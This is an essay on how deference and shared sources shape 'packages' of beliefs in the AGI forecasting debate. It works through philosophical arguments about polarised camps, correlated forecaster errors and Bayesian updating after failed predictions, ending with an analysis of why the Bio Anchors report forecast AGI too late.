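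The objection probably applies less to the AGI debate than to party politics. Few people inherit a view of AGI from their parents, and someone who joins an AI safety organisation or a group studying technology and society probably already shared some of its values. They may still pick up other values there, such as how much risk to accept for faster medical progress.

Woodard's second complaint is that the people who most need a guide are the worst at choosing one. She cites research in which relying on shortcuts such as party labels made politically inexperienced voters less likely to pick the candidate they would have picked if fully informed. Shortcuts generally helped experienced voters, but their chance of choosing correctly fell from 77% to 58% when the opposing party didn't fit its stereotype.

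Newcomers to the AGI debate face the same difficulty. They can't easily judge a forecasting model, so they have to go by job titles, confidence or the opinions of friends. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recounts a half-joking idea of assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it and planning a career around the result. The post concludes that there is no neutral way to defer. Choosing superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gives weight to track record, while choosing the heads of AI companies gives weight to inside information. You need some idea of what makes an AI forecast reliable before you can pick, so deferring well takes some of the work it was supposed to save.

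People also trust those who share their politics on subjects where doing so makes no sense. In an experiment that both Woodard and van Doorn discuss, participants had to classify unfamiliar shapes called "blaps" and could ask others for help. They preferred to ask people who shared their politics rather than people who were better at the task. Van Doorn suggests that they thought like-minded people were less likely to fool around in a trivial experiment. But the participants could see how accurate each person had been, so they could already have spotted anyone who wasn't trying.

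### Whom do people trust on timelines?

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, observed that it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines and to have an answer ready. He suspected that few had worked out their own view, and that everyone's knowledge of timelines might come from the same ten or so people. If so, people would be too confident, mistaking repetition for new evidence. Friends who talked mostly to one another would also arrive at similar dates for no good reason. Clarke asked people to say whom they were deferring to and how. For example, someone might say they had spent half an hour putting their own numbers into another researcher's model without checking its assumptions.

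*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a frequent topic. Respondents named the three sources they deferred to most on timelines. The two most common answers were their own judgment and Ajeya Cotra, each named at least twice as often as any other source. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky formed a middle group, each named about twice as often as anyone below them. When Clarke weighted first choices more heavily, the order changed a little but the pattern didn't.

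The five people at the top represented about three independent views. Clarke put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments, and he named it after the funder Open Philanthropy. He put Yudkowsky in a MIRI cluster and Kokotajlo in a cluster by himself.

Clarke's fear was only partly justified, because respondents named a wider variety of people than he had expected and more respondents said they had their own view. But some of the less popular sources may have deferred to the popular ones. People may also enjoy saying that they have their own view, and one reader suggested that the survey showed only whom people claim to defer to. Clarke warns that the respondents were probably not typical even of the forums' users. The survey also can't show how much people who expect AGI late defer to one another.

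Cotra's best-known forecast came from a report that used comparisons with biology, including the human brain, to estimate how much computing power AGI would need. Two readers who argued about the report under Clarke's appeal agreed that its estimates were several orders of magnitude too high. If they were right, everyone who relied on the report expected AGI too late for the same reason.

Leading forecasters also rely on one another. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the views of researchers Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt helped persuade Kokotajlo to assume slower growth in AI's help to programmers. Lifland co-wrote the update with him, so agreement between their forecasts is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers. Still, taking colleagues seriously may well have improved Kokotajlo's forecast.

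### Impressions and beliefs

People can defer without misleading others if they keep their independent impressions separate from their all-things-considered beliefs. An independent impression is what someone would conclude from the evidence and arguments they have assessed themselves. An all-things-considered belief also takes other people's views into account. Someone can have the impression that AGI is 80% likely by 2035 and still believe the chance is 50%, because many well-informed people disagree with them. It usually makes sense to act on the belief, but the impression is more useful to other people, because they can combine it with other impressions without counting anyone's opinion twice.

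Suppose three friends separately consider whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Anna's impression is 90%, and Ben's and Chloe's are both 30%, so the average is 50%. Now suppose they speak in turn, and each states the average of their own impression and whatever they have heard so far. Anna says 90%. Ben averages that with his 30% and says 60%. Chloe averages 90%, 60% and 30% and also says 60%. A stranger who asks all three and averages their answers will conclude that the chance is 70%.

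If Ben speaks first, he says 30%, Chloe says 30% and Anna says 50%. The stranger's average is now 37%. The evidence is the same and nobody has reasoned dishonestly, but the group's apparent view depends heavily on who spoke first. In both cases the friends also seem to agree more than they do.

Some forecasters try to prevent this. *Broad timelines* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that experts disagree so much that people should spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates. One commenter on the essay gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. These numbers are close to what the commenter would believe without deferring to others, and are given that way "to avoid deference cascades". Deferring would make the commenter's median somewhat later, but would also raise the chance of very early dates. The commenter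 admits that the two views are hard to separate, because even the one without deference comes from talking to a wide range of people.

The phrase "all things considered" can be confusing. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses it mainly to mean a forecast adjusted for whatever the authors' model leaves out. One author thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. The cut mostly reflected his own judgment about the model, so he may not have allowed for what everyone else thinks.

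### Twenty forecasters can be worth two

The damage that shared sources do to a crowd's accuracy depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate. The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts whose average would be as accurate as the average of the forecasts you actually have. If n forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair correlate at r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

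To derive the formula, let σ² be the variance of one forecast's error, which measures how far off the forecast tends to be. The average of m independent forecasts has an error variance of σ²/m. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because the shared part of the errors doesn't cancel out. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

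| Correlation between errors | 20 forecasters are worth | 100 forecasters are worth | No crowd is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Even a weak correlation between forecasters matters in a large crowd. If the correlation is 0.1, adding 80 forecasters to a group of 20 helps only about as much as adding two independent ones.

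Fairly ordinary deference can produce a correlation of 0.5 between forecasters' errors. Suppose twenty forecasters each have an independent impression of the date of AGI that is typically off by ten years. They all read the same outside expert, who is equally accurate, and each publishes a date halfway between the expert's and their own. The published dates are typically off by only seven years, but their errors correlate at 0.5, so the twenty dates are about as informative as two independent ones. Their average is typically off by about five years, whereas the average of the original impressions would have been off by about two. A reader who treated the published dates as independent would expect their average to be off by only a year and a half.

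So deference can make every member of a group more accurate while making the group as a whole less accurate. The group loses less accuracy if the expert is much better than everyone else, and almost none if people also publish the impressions they had before deferring. Forecasters' errors can also correlate because they studied the same data, even if they never read one another. AGI will arrive only once, so nobody can directly measure how correlated the errors about its date are, but forecasts of earlier milestones could give a rough idea.

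### Whole packages and their mirror images

Deference produces packages only when each person relies on the same source for many questions. Someone who followed a chip analyst on computing costs, a historian on the spread of technology and a diplomat on treaties could end up with almost any combination of views. But it is easier to find one trustworthy person than ten, and most well-known writers on AGI offer opinions on all these subjects.

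Suppose an expert has studied four questions closely and has an 80% chance of being right about each. She also has opinions on six others, where she does no better than a coin toss. Her followers adopt all ten opinions, so they agree as fully about the six as about the four. If one of the six is about open-source AI, an outsider who sees a thousand people hold the same unusual view of it may assume that the view has a strong argument behind it, when it began as one person's guess.

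Trusting the same people could explain some of the combinations that puzzled Korzekwa. If a writer who argued persuasively for early AGI also happened to think narrow AI has almost no strategic importance, many readers would have learned both beliefs from the same essays. In the other camp, someone who trusts Narayanan and Kapoor on how slowly hospitals adopt new software might also accept their opposition to nonproliferation, even though it depends on quite different evidence.

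Policy views also involve value judgments. Woodard distinguishes between believing there should be a $15 minimum wage because Bernie Sanders says so and believing his claim that it would reduce poverty without eliminating jobs, then drawing your own conclusion about the policy. Someone could likewise accept Kokotajlo's estimate of the danger from AI and still decide for themselves how much medical progress to give up to reduce it. If they adopt his policy on trust, they also adopt his judgment about that tradeoff.

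Woodard recommends that people form fewer opinions. They could study the issues they care about most, rely on a wider range of guides, and suspend judgment or hold weaker views on the rest. Someone who follows AI forecasts closely doesn't need a position on open-source models. With this approach, beliefs would come in packages less often without anyone having to become an expert on everything, but voters and officials sometimes have to choose before they have time to study a question.

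People can also form a package by adopting the opposite of what a group they distrust believes, which Woodard calls anti-deference. She describes research in which Republicans who learned that Democrats support equality of opportunity reduced their own support for it, by more than Democrats increased theirs. But distrusting a source is a reason to ignore it, not to believe the opposite, unless the source is wrong more than half the time. The expert with ten opinions is right about 62% of the time on average, so a group that always took the opposite side would be right only about 38% of the time.

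If one group follows her and another opposes whatever she says, the two will disagree about all ten questions. Her opponents will hold a package as uniform as her followers', including firm views on the six questions where she was guessing. The two groups could argue about those six questions for years without anyone in either group having studied them. Hedden models camps that form around opinion leaders in a similar way.

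## What are the chances that one camp is right about everything?

If the followers of the expert with ten opinions were right about all ten, the people who oppose whatever she says would be wrong about all ten. The same is true of any two camps that give opposite answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. So anyone who thinks their own camp is right on every question must also think that a large group of people, many of them clever and well informed, is wrong on every question. Joshi and Huemer both argue that such consistent error would be very hard to explain, and that members of a camp should therefore trust their own package less.

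### Joshi's challenge

Joshi writes about American politics but says his argument applies wherever people polarise on enough orthogonal questions. It has six steps:

1. Two camps give opposite answers to many questions.
2. Many of these questions are orthogonal, so one mistaken belief would not make someone wrong about all of them.
3. A person who always takes her camp's side is justified only if her camp is reliable on the disputed questions.
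4. If her camp is reliable on them, the other camp is anti-reliable, meaning that it is wrong more often than guessing would be.
5. It is hard to think of a realistic way of forming beliefs that would make people anti-reliable on many unrelated subjects.
6. So it is more likely that neither camp is reliable, and that people hold their packages for reasons that have little to do with truth.

Joshi's first step relies on data from Simon Cullen, who asked 406 people on a website for small paid tasks how much they agreed with nine political statements. Views on the minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with views on whether the police unfairly target African Americans. Views on carbon taxes correlated at 0.38 with views on same-sex marriage. A single component, roughly the left-right axis, explained 44.2% of the variation in all nine answers, compared with about 11% if the answers had been unrelated.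 If every pair of answers were equally correlated, 44.2% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.37.

These are strong correlations for a survey, but they leave more than half of the variation unexplained, so many respondents must have held mixed views. Joshi's argument does not apply to them, because someone who agrees with liberals on five of the nine issues and with conservatives on four need not think that either side is anti-reliable. The argument also does not apply to people such as libertarians and Marxists, who might derive most of their views from one principle.

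Joshi explains why a second camp is so suspicious by imagining that the general public takes a hard physics exam. Physicists would mostly give the right answers, and everyone else would guess. On questions with two options, the guessers would get about half right, and their mistakes would be scattered. The physicists could ignore this disagreement because they know more. But the exam would produce only one cluster of matching answers, the physicists'. If a second group all gave the same wrong answers, their agreement would need an explanation.

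In a passage that Hedden quotes, Huemer likewise says that the beliefs of stupid or ignorant people should at worst be unrelated to the truth, not systematically opposed to it. If there were only one cluster of political beliefs, it could be true, but Huemer thinks the existence of an opposite cluster strongly suggests that neither is.

Piovarchy (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, points out that a truly anti-reliable person, such as someone who always guessed coin tosses wrong, would be as useful to a gambler as someone who always guessed them right. He thinks such people are incredibly rare. He also notes that a person who guesses the roll of a die will be wrong five times out of six without being anti-reliable. Similarly, if two camps name different decades for the arrival of AGI, both may be wrong without either being anti-reliable. Joshi's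 challenge is strongest for questions with two possible answers, such as whether governments will respond to a warning shot.

People who think the other side is anti-reliable should also, oddly, become less confident of a claim when the other side agrees with it. *Zetetic intransigence and democratic participation* (Joshi, 2025) gives the example of an airport car park. If everyone agrees that it needs an extension, these people should become less sure that it does. If you are 80% confident of something and learn that people who are right only 30% of the time agree with you, your confidence should fall to 63% (0.24 / 0.38). Both AGI camps support transparency requirements for AI companies, and presumably nobody in either camp sees the other's support as a reason for doubt.

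### Is a wrong camp so hard to explain?

Hedden's first objection is that the camps agree about far more than they dispute. American liberals and conservatives both think that slavery should be illegal and that the United States should not launch a nuclear attack on Britain. People stop thinking of a question as political once both sides give the same answer. A camp could therefore be wrong about every disputed question and still be right about most questions.

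Suppose one camp answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 44. The first camp will be right on about 32 of those and the second on about 12, or 27%. The second camp does better than guessing overall but much worse than guessing on the disputed questions. This happens because the camps disagree only when one of them is wrong, not because the second camp's members are drawn to false answers.

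This weakens the fourth and fifth steps of Joshi's argument, but it gives little support to anyone who thinks their camp is right about everything. The better camp in this example is right about 73% of the disputed questions, so it has only an 8% chance of being right about eight of them in a row.

The calculation also treats each camp as one person, so it doesn't explain why so many people in the weaker camp make the same mistakes. From Joshi's exam, we would expect their mistakes to be scattered. He considers several explanations. Low intelligence would scatter people's answers, and research has found no significant difference in intelligence between the two sides. Distrust of experts could push people in one direction, but each side distrusts different experts. Conservatives are more sceptical of climate scientists, for instance, but their views on economic policy are often closer to economists'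 views.

Joshi finds more promise in a theory by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which holds that liberals respond mainly to harm and unfairness, while conservatives also respond to disloyalty, disrespect for authority and the violation of sacred things. A liberal could say that these three extra concerns mislead conservatives on exactly the issues the two sides dispute, while a conservative could say that they reveal moral truths liberals miss. Either story would explain how a whole camp could go wrong together, but choosing between them requires an argument about which concerns are sound. Joshi also doubts some of the evidence, since conservatives will naturally score higher on a questionnaire that measures respect for the sacred by asking about chastity.

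Joshi accepts that a large group can be anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than chance, on unrelated subjects, but he argues that anyone who accuses a group of this owes an explanation. The general public, for example, disagrees systematically with economists about trade, profits and employment, perhaps because human intuitions about exchange evolved in small groups. Each AGI camp could offer a similar explanation for the other's errors. If AI is about to automate its own research, people who predict its pace from the histories of electricity and the internet will be wrong about many things in the same direction. If it isn't, people who have spent years extrapolating steep trends will make the same kind of correlated errors.

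Ordinary distrust could also produce two camps. In *Interthematic Polarization*, Dellsén considers a woman who disagrees with a man about one topic and then hears his opinion on an unrelated one. She thinks he was wrong about the first because he reasoned badly or had misleading evidence. People who reason badly about one topic are somewhat more likely to reason badly about another, and people with misleading evidence on one topic often use the same sources for the next. So she can reasonably trust him less on the new topic than she would trust someone who agreed with her on the first. If everyone does this, views on the two topics become correlated even though nobody has been irrational.

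Dellsén argues that camps need not consist of irrational people, but the argument gives an individual member little reassurance. It depends on her first belief being true, and members of the opposite camp assume the same about theirs. If her first belief was wrong, each time she distrusts someone because of it, she will move further from people who could have corrected her.

### A crowd around the truth

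Hedden goes further and argues that finding yourself in one of several camps should make you more confident that you are right about everything. He imagines a large population and a list of orthogonal yes-or-no questions. Some people choose a leader at random and copy all the leader's answers. The rest think independently, and each has the same chance, better than 50%, of getting any given question right. The leaders come from this independent group, so followers are just as accurate on each question as everyone else.

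If an independent thinker has probability p of getting each question right, the probability of one particular set of answers to n questions, with m of them right, is

p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m)

Because p is greater than 1 − p, replacing a wrong answer with the right one always makes a set of answers more probable. With ten questions and p = 0.6, the probability of getting all ten right is about 0.006. The probability of a particular set with one mistake is about 0.004, and of a particular set with four mistakes, about 0.0012. Most people will make about four mistakes, but there are 210 ways to make exactly four, so these people will be divided among many different sets. The completely correct set will therefore be the most common one among independent thinkers.

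In a large enough population, independent thinkers cluster around the truth, and any other clusters consist of people following leaders. If you learn that there are two clusters and that you are at the centre of one, but you can't tell whether it is the one around the truth, your chance of being right about everything rises from 0.006 to about 0.5. Huemer asked why an opposite cluster would exist if one side had the truth, and Hedden answers that its members followed someone who was mistaken.

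Hedden concedes that his model is probably unrealistic in many respects, and that the cluster around the truth might be small and obscure rather than one of the two famous parties. But he thinks the main conclusion needs only a good number of independent thinkers who do better than chance on every question. Both conditions are doubtful for AGI.

### A community of three hundred

Hedden assumes in a footnote that the population is large enough for the share of people giving each set of answers to closely match the probability of that set. There may be enough American voters for this, but there are too few AGI forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 chosen experts, and probably few other groups of serious AI forecasters are much larger.

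Suppose 300 forecasters independently answer ten unrelated questions, and each has a 60% chance of getting any one right. On average, about 1.8 of them will get all ten right, and about 1.2 will give any particular set of answers with exactly one mistake. There is a 16% chance that nobody will get all ten right. Nobody looking at the results would see a cluster around the truth, and anyone who was right about everything would seem to have an odd mixture of views.

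If two other forecasters each attracted forty followers, outsiders would see two camps, but neither would consist of independent thinkers, as the clusters in Hedden's model do. A member's chance of being right about all ten questions would be 0.6%, the same as her leader's, and being in a camp would not have raised it.

The result depends on how accurate the forecasters are:

| Accuracy on each question | One person's chance of getting all ten right | Number out of 300 who get all ten right | Number out of 300 who share one particular set with a single mistake |
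|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 32 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 105 | 11.6 |

With 80% accuracy on each of ten questions, about 32 people in a community of 300 would be right about everything, enough to form a visible cluster. With 60%, about 30 of 5,000 independent thinkers would be right about everything, but for each question about 20 others would be wrong on that one alone, so the fully correct group would hardly stand out. Clarke found that the five people whom forum users trusted most on timelines represented about three independent views, which suggests that the AGI debate has far fewer than 5,000 independent thinkers.

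### Can forecasters beat chance on unprecedented questions?

Some evidence on accuracy comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events related to threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which domain experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. The experts had given a 21% to 44% chance to the results AI achieved on three other tests, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%.

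Both groups thought each of the four outcomes was less likely than not, and all four happened. These misses should not count as four separate failures, because they largely reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Still, they show how a shared expectation can make nearly everyone wrong in the same direction. The forecasters overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

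Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat that rule either. The forecasters who were most and least accurate on these short-term questions held similar views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the results don't show whether a high or a low p(doom) is right.

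More recent forecasts also seem to have been too cautious. In spring 2026 the same institute asked Murphy and colleagues' panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

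These questions at least had precedents, because earlier models had taken the same tests. Nobody has a record of predicting whether an AI far cleverer than people will try to seize power. Careful thought about that may still help, and it would be strange if it did no better than a coin toss on every such question. But Hedden's argument works only if people beat chance on each question, not just on average.

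Hedden adapts his model from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet put forward in 1785. According to the theorem, the majority of a group of independent voters, each more likely to be right than wrong, becomes almost infallible as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) argues that these two assumptions, independence and better-than-chance accuracy, are seldom realistic together. People who never influence one another still share evidence, concepts and methods, so their errors are correlated. A theorist can restore independence by looking only at cases where the shared evidence is the same, but in some of those cases the evidence is misleading, and most people will then be wrong.

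Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe a government that consults economists in late 2007 about whether a recession is coming. The government stops them from talking to one another and adopts the majority view. But if they all see the same reassuring figures about banks, or all assume that certain financial risks are unrelated, consulting more of them hardly helps. In the extreme case, they are either all right or all wrong.

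Hedden's independent cluster would be centred away from the truth if some questions mislead most people who think about them independently. Suppose each of ten questions has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that none of them does is about 35%. Otherwise, even millions of independent thinkers would cluster around a package with at least one false answer. Under these assumptions, someone at the centre of one of two clusters would have about a 17% chance of being right about everything, rather than 50%.

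### When one model lies behind the answers

So far we have treated the questions as independent. If one person's answers share a cause, they can be much more likely to all be right, even though shared causes make a crowd of forecasters less useful.

Take eight yes-or-no cruxes and a camp with a 70% chance of being right about each. If its successes are independent, its chance of being right about all eight is

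0.7⁸ = 0.058

or 5.8%. Its chance of being wrong about all eight is 0.3⁸, which is 0.007%.

Now suppose that the camp works out all eight answers from a core model, such as the belief that AI will soon take over AI research. The model has a 60% chance of being right. If it is right, the camp gets each crux right with probability 0.95, and if it is wrong, with probability 0.325. The camp's overall accuracy on each crux is still 70%, since 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.7. But the chance of being right about all eight is now

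0.6 × 0.95⁸ + 0.4 × 0.325⁸ = 0.40

and the chance of being wrong about all eight is

0.6 × 0.05⁸ + 0.4 × 0.675⁸ = 0.017

| Cruxes the camp gets right | If its successes are independent | If they depend on a core model |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 5.8% | 40% |
| 6 or 7 | 49% | 21% |
| 3 to 5 | 44% | 20% |
| 1 or 2 | 1.1% | 18% |
| None | 0.007% | 1.7% |

The core model makes the camp about seven times as likely to be right about every crux and about 260 times as likely to be wrong about every crux. The camp's chance of being wrong about most of them rises from 6% to 30%, even though its accuracy on each question is still 70%.

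A camp with a false core model is right less than a third of the time, which makes it anti-reliable. The false model explains the camp's errors, just as the wrong value for the moon's gravity explains the engineer's. The core model in this example therefore meets Joshi's challenge, provided that it really does bear on all eight cruxes.

Joshi warns against finding a separate principle for every few issues, because if five principles lie behind nine disputes, someone still has to explain why the other side is wrong about all five. The same is true of AGI packages. Narayanan and Kapoor's bundle, for example, seems to consist of an economic part and a safety part that share only a few premises. If two independent models lay behind four cruxes each, with the same probabilities as before, the camp's chance of being right about all eight would be 24% instead of 40%.

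Even at 40%, the camp is more likely than not to be wrong about something. The rival camp gives the opposite answers, so it is right about everything only if the first camp is wrong about everything, which has a probability of 1.7%. In this example, that leaves a 58% chance that neither camp is right about everything, even though one has a good model and uses it well.

### How much should a camp member moderate?

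In Joshi's view, the pressure to moderate is greatest for a person who holds every opinion in the package with great confidence, and it grows with the number of orthogonal questions and the distance between the camps. She can become less confident or adopt less extreme versions of her views, such as favoring a minimum wage of $12 instead of $15. She shouldn't pick four or five beliefs and switch sides on them, because that would be no better than consulting tea leaves, even though it would make her views look more balanced.

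He also recommends that she look for the evidence the other side has seen. Members of each camp may be reasoning sensibly from what they have read but have read only half of what matters. Someone who knows AGI mainly through forecasting models could study how long hospitals take to adopt new software, and someone who knows it mainly through the history of technology could examine the forecasting models. If they then changed their minds, it would be because of evidence about AI and not only because people disagree.

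Joshi's 2025 article calculates how much a single disagreement should lower someone's confidence. Suppose you are 90% reliable on a subject and the person who disagrees with you is 60% reliable. Your odds of being right fall from 9:1 to 6:1, so your confidence should fall to 86%. If you started at 70%, it should fall to 61%. The calculation assumes independent errors, so a thousand opponents who all took their answer from one writer count as roughly one opponent.

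Hedden recommends confidence of nearly 100% in any answer that both camps give, and about 50% in your own answer where two camps disagree. The second figure is close to what Joshi's method gives if you think your opponents are as reliable as you are. The two philosophers offer similar advice about any single disputed answer, though only one of them thinks camps are suspicious. They differ about the whole package. In Hedden's model the answers at the centre of a cluster are either all right or all wrong, so someone who is 50% sure of each of ten disputed answers can also be 50% sure that all ten are right. If the answers were independent, she should be only 0.1% sure of that.

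Hedden's 50% is a starting point for people with no evidence about which camp is better. Direct evidence about a question can justify much more confidence, and so can knowing that you reached your answers independently. In his model, someone who realises that she copied a leader should become almost certain that the other camp is right, because only one camp can consist of followers. That would be terrible advice in a community of 300, where both camps probably consist of followers. His advice about agreed answers is risky there too. In 2022, experts and superforecasters agreed that AI was unlikely to win a gold medal in mathematics by 2025, but AI systems achieved gold-medal scores that year.

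A member of an AGI camp should therefore treat answers that depend on one core model differently from the rest of the package. The other camp's disagreement on those answers is mainly evidence against the model, and she should count it once. In the example with eight cruxes, she might lower her confidence in the model from 60% to 50% after meeting equally careful people who reject it. Her confidence in each answer would then fall from 70% to 64%, and her chance of being right about all eight from 40% to 33%. If she instead treated the eight disagreements as independent and lowered her confidence in each answer to 50%, her chance of being right about everything would be 0.4%, which is much too low if the model connects the answers.

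She should moderate her confidence much more on answers that the core model doesn't support. Korzekwa's examples are good candidates, such as the belief that warning shots will change nobody's behaviour. If she got this belief from the same essays that persuaded her about timelines, and has never examined how governments respond to disasters, her confidence should be close to 50%. If she has examined it, she may keep a firmer view, but she should base it on what she found about governments, not on how convincing the essays were about AI.

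Moderating its views can put a group at a disadvantage if the other side doesn't do the same. Joshi describes two groups that start with extreme policies because each has seen only part of the evidence. One group reads widely and comes to support a moderate policy. The other reads nothing new and keeps its position, so the average opinion moves towards the group that made less effort. The philosopher Alex Worsnip suggests that people who become less confident only because others disagree can believe the moderated view but vote according to their own assessment of the evidence, much as a forecaster can publish an independent impression. Joshi points out that this doesn't help people who have read the other side's evidence, because their own assessment has changed too. If only one AGI camp studies the other's work, governments may hear a moderate proposal from that camp and an extreme one from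 the other, and Joshi sees no entirely satisfactory way to prevent this.

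## When one belief fails, should the rest of the package change, and does it?

Disagreement with another camp is at most a hint that something in a package is wrong, while a failed prediction proves it. But the failure doesn't show which belief is wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it also requires assumptions about their instruments and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, at least one of these beliefs is false, and logic alone can't identify which. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all our beliefs about the world, holding that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of the others. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis.

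Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this problem twice. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory of gravity and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. When Mercury strayed too, Le Verrier protected Newton's theory in the same way, by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

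In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for when such protection becomes evasion. He divided a research programme into a hard core, which its followers refuse to give up, and a belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when predictions fail. Changing the belt is legitimate if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, as happened with Neptune. If the changes only explain failures after the fact, the programme is degenerating. Lakatos set no time limit, so his friend Paul Feyerabend complained that no one could use the test to decide when to abandon a programme. Assigning probabilities doesn't produce a deadline either, but it lets us work out how fast confidence in the core should fall.

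### How much blame should the core take?

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of a core model, that AI will soon take over AI research, and 60% sure of an auxiliary claim, that companies will give AI enough computing power this year to run its own experiments. She thinks the two are independent. If both are true, progress must visibly speed up this year. If either is false, the lack of a speed-up is no surprise. The year passes without a visible speed-up.

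Before the year began, she gave a 54% chance to both beliefs being true, 36% to only the core, 6% to only the auxiliary claim and 4% to neither. She now has to rule out the first possibility, which leaves 46%. Her confidence in the core should be

0.36 / 0.46 = 0.78

and in the auxiliary claim

0.06 / 0.46 = 0.13

She can reasonably put most of the blame on the auxiliary claim, because she was less sure of it. Suppose she replaces it with a new claim, again at 60%, and the same thing happens the next year and the year after:

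| Failed predictions | Confidence in the core model | Confidence in the latest auxiliary claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 78% | 13% |
| 2 | 59% | 25% |
| 3 | 37% | 38% |

By the third failure, she should think the core is more likely false than true. Each excuse may have been sensible when she made it, but she would be wrong to blame the auxiliary claim every time and begin each new year 90% sure of the core.

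A sceptic who follows the same rule will blame a different belief. If he is only 30% sure of the core and also 60% sure of the first auxiliary claim, one failure should lower his confidence in the core to 15%, but his confidence in the auxiliary claim only to 51%. He will say that the year refuted her model, and she will say that companies were slow to hand over the computers, though neither has to be biased.

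Successful new predictions, which Lakatos's test requires, can restore her confidence in the core. Suppose her third repair leads to a prediction that is certain to come true if the core is right and has a 25% chance of coming true otherwise. If it comes true, her confidence in the core should rise from 37% to 70%.

The rest of her package should change only as far as it depends on the core. In the earlier example of eight cruxes, a camp got each crux right with probability 0.95 if its core model was right and 0.325 if the model was wrong. With those numbers, her confidence in each crux should fall from 89% to 81% after one failure and to 55% after three. Her belief that warning shots will change nobody's behaviour should hardly move, because a year of slow progress is not evidence about governments. It should move a little if she got it from the same writer who persuaded her of the core.

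People can therefore go wrong by changing their beliefs too little or by changing beliefs that the failure didn't affect. Four recent cases show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether someone has made either mistake.

### The forecast that was twenty years too late

In 2020 Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on computing and the brain, known as Bio Anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives its main results as a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2026 the median date of 2052 looked about twenty years too late.

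Alexander tried to find out why in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. In the Bio Anchors report, Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, using a weighted average of five guesses, some based on the human brain and one on all the brains in evolutionary history. She then estimated how fast "effective compute" would grow. Effective compute is the computation available for training multiplied by the efficiency with which researchers can use it. Her forecast for AGI was the date when effective compute would reach the amount needed to train it.

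Alexander thinks the first step held up surprisingly well. The second step went wrong because Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Together with a few smaller errors, this led her to forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, the forecast date of AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

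Cotra had relied mainly on a study of programs that recognise images, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to about 30 months because many researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, which nobody could do for an AI that didn't exist. Later research showed that progress is slower on easy tasks, where people have already found the simplest improvements, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and that readers might well shorten the halving time instead.

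A rough calculation shows how much depended on this figure. Alexander puts the distance at about twelve orders of magnitude, a trillionfold increase in effective compute. In the table, Cotra's other assumptions stay fixed and growth never slows, so the years are useful only for comparison.

| Assumed time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to a trillionfold increase |
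|---|---|---|
| 30 months (Cotra's estimate) | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| 16 months (the AlexNet study) | 4.7-fold | 18 |
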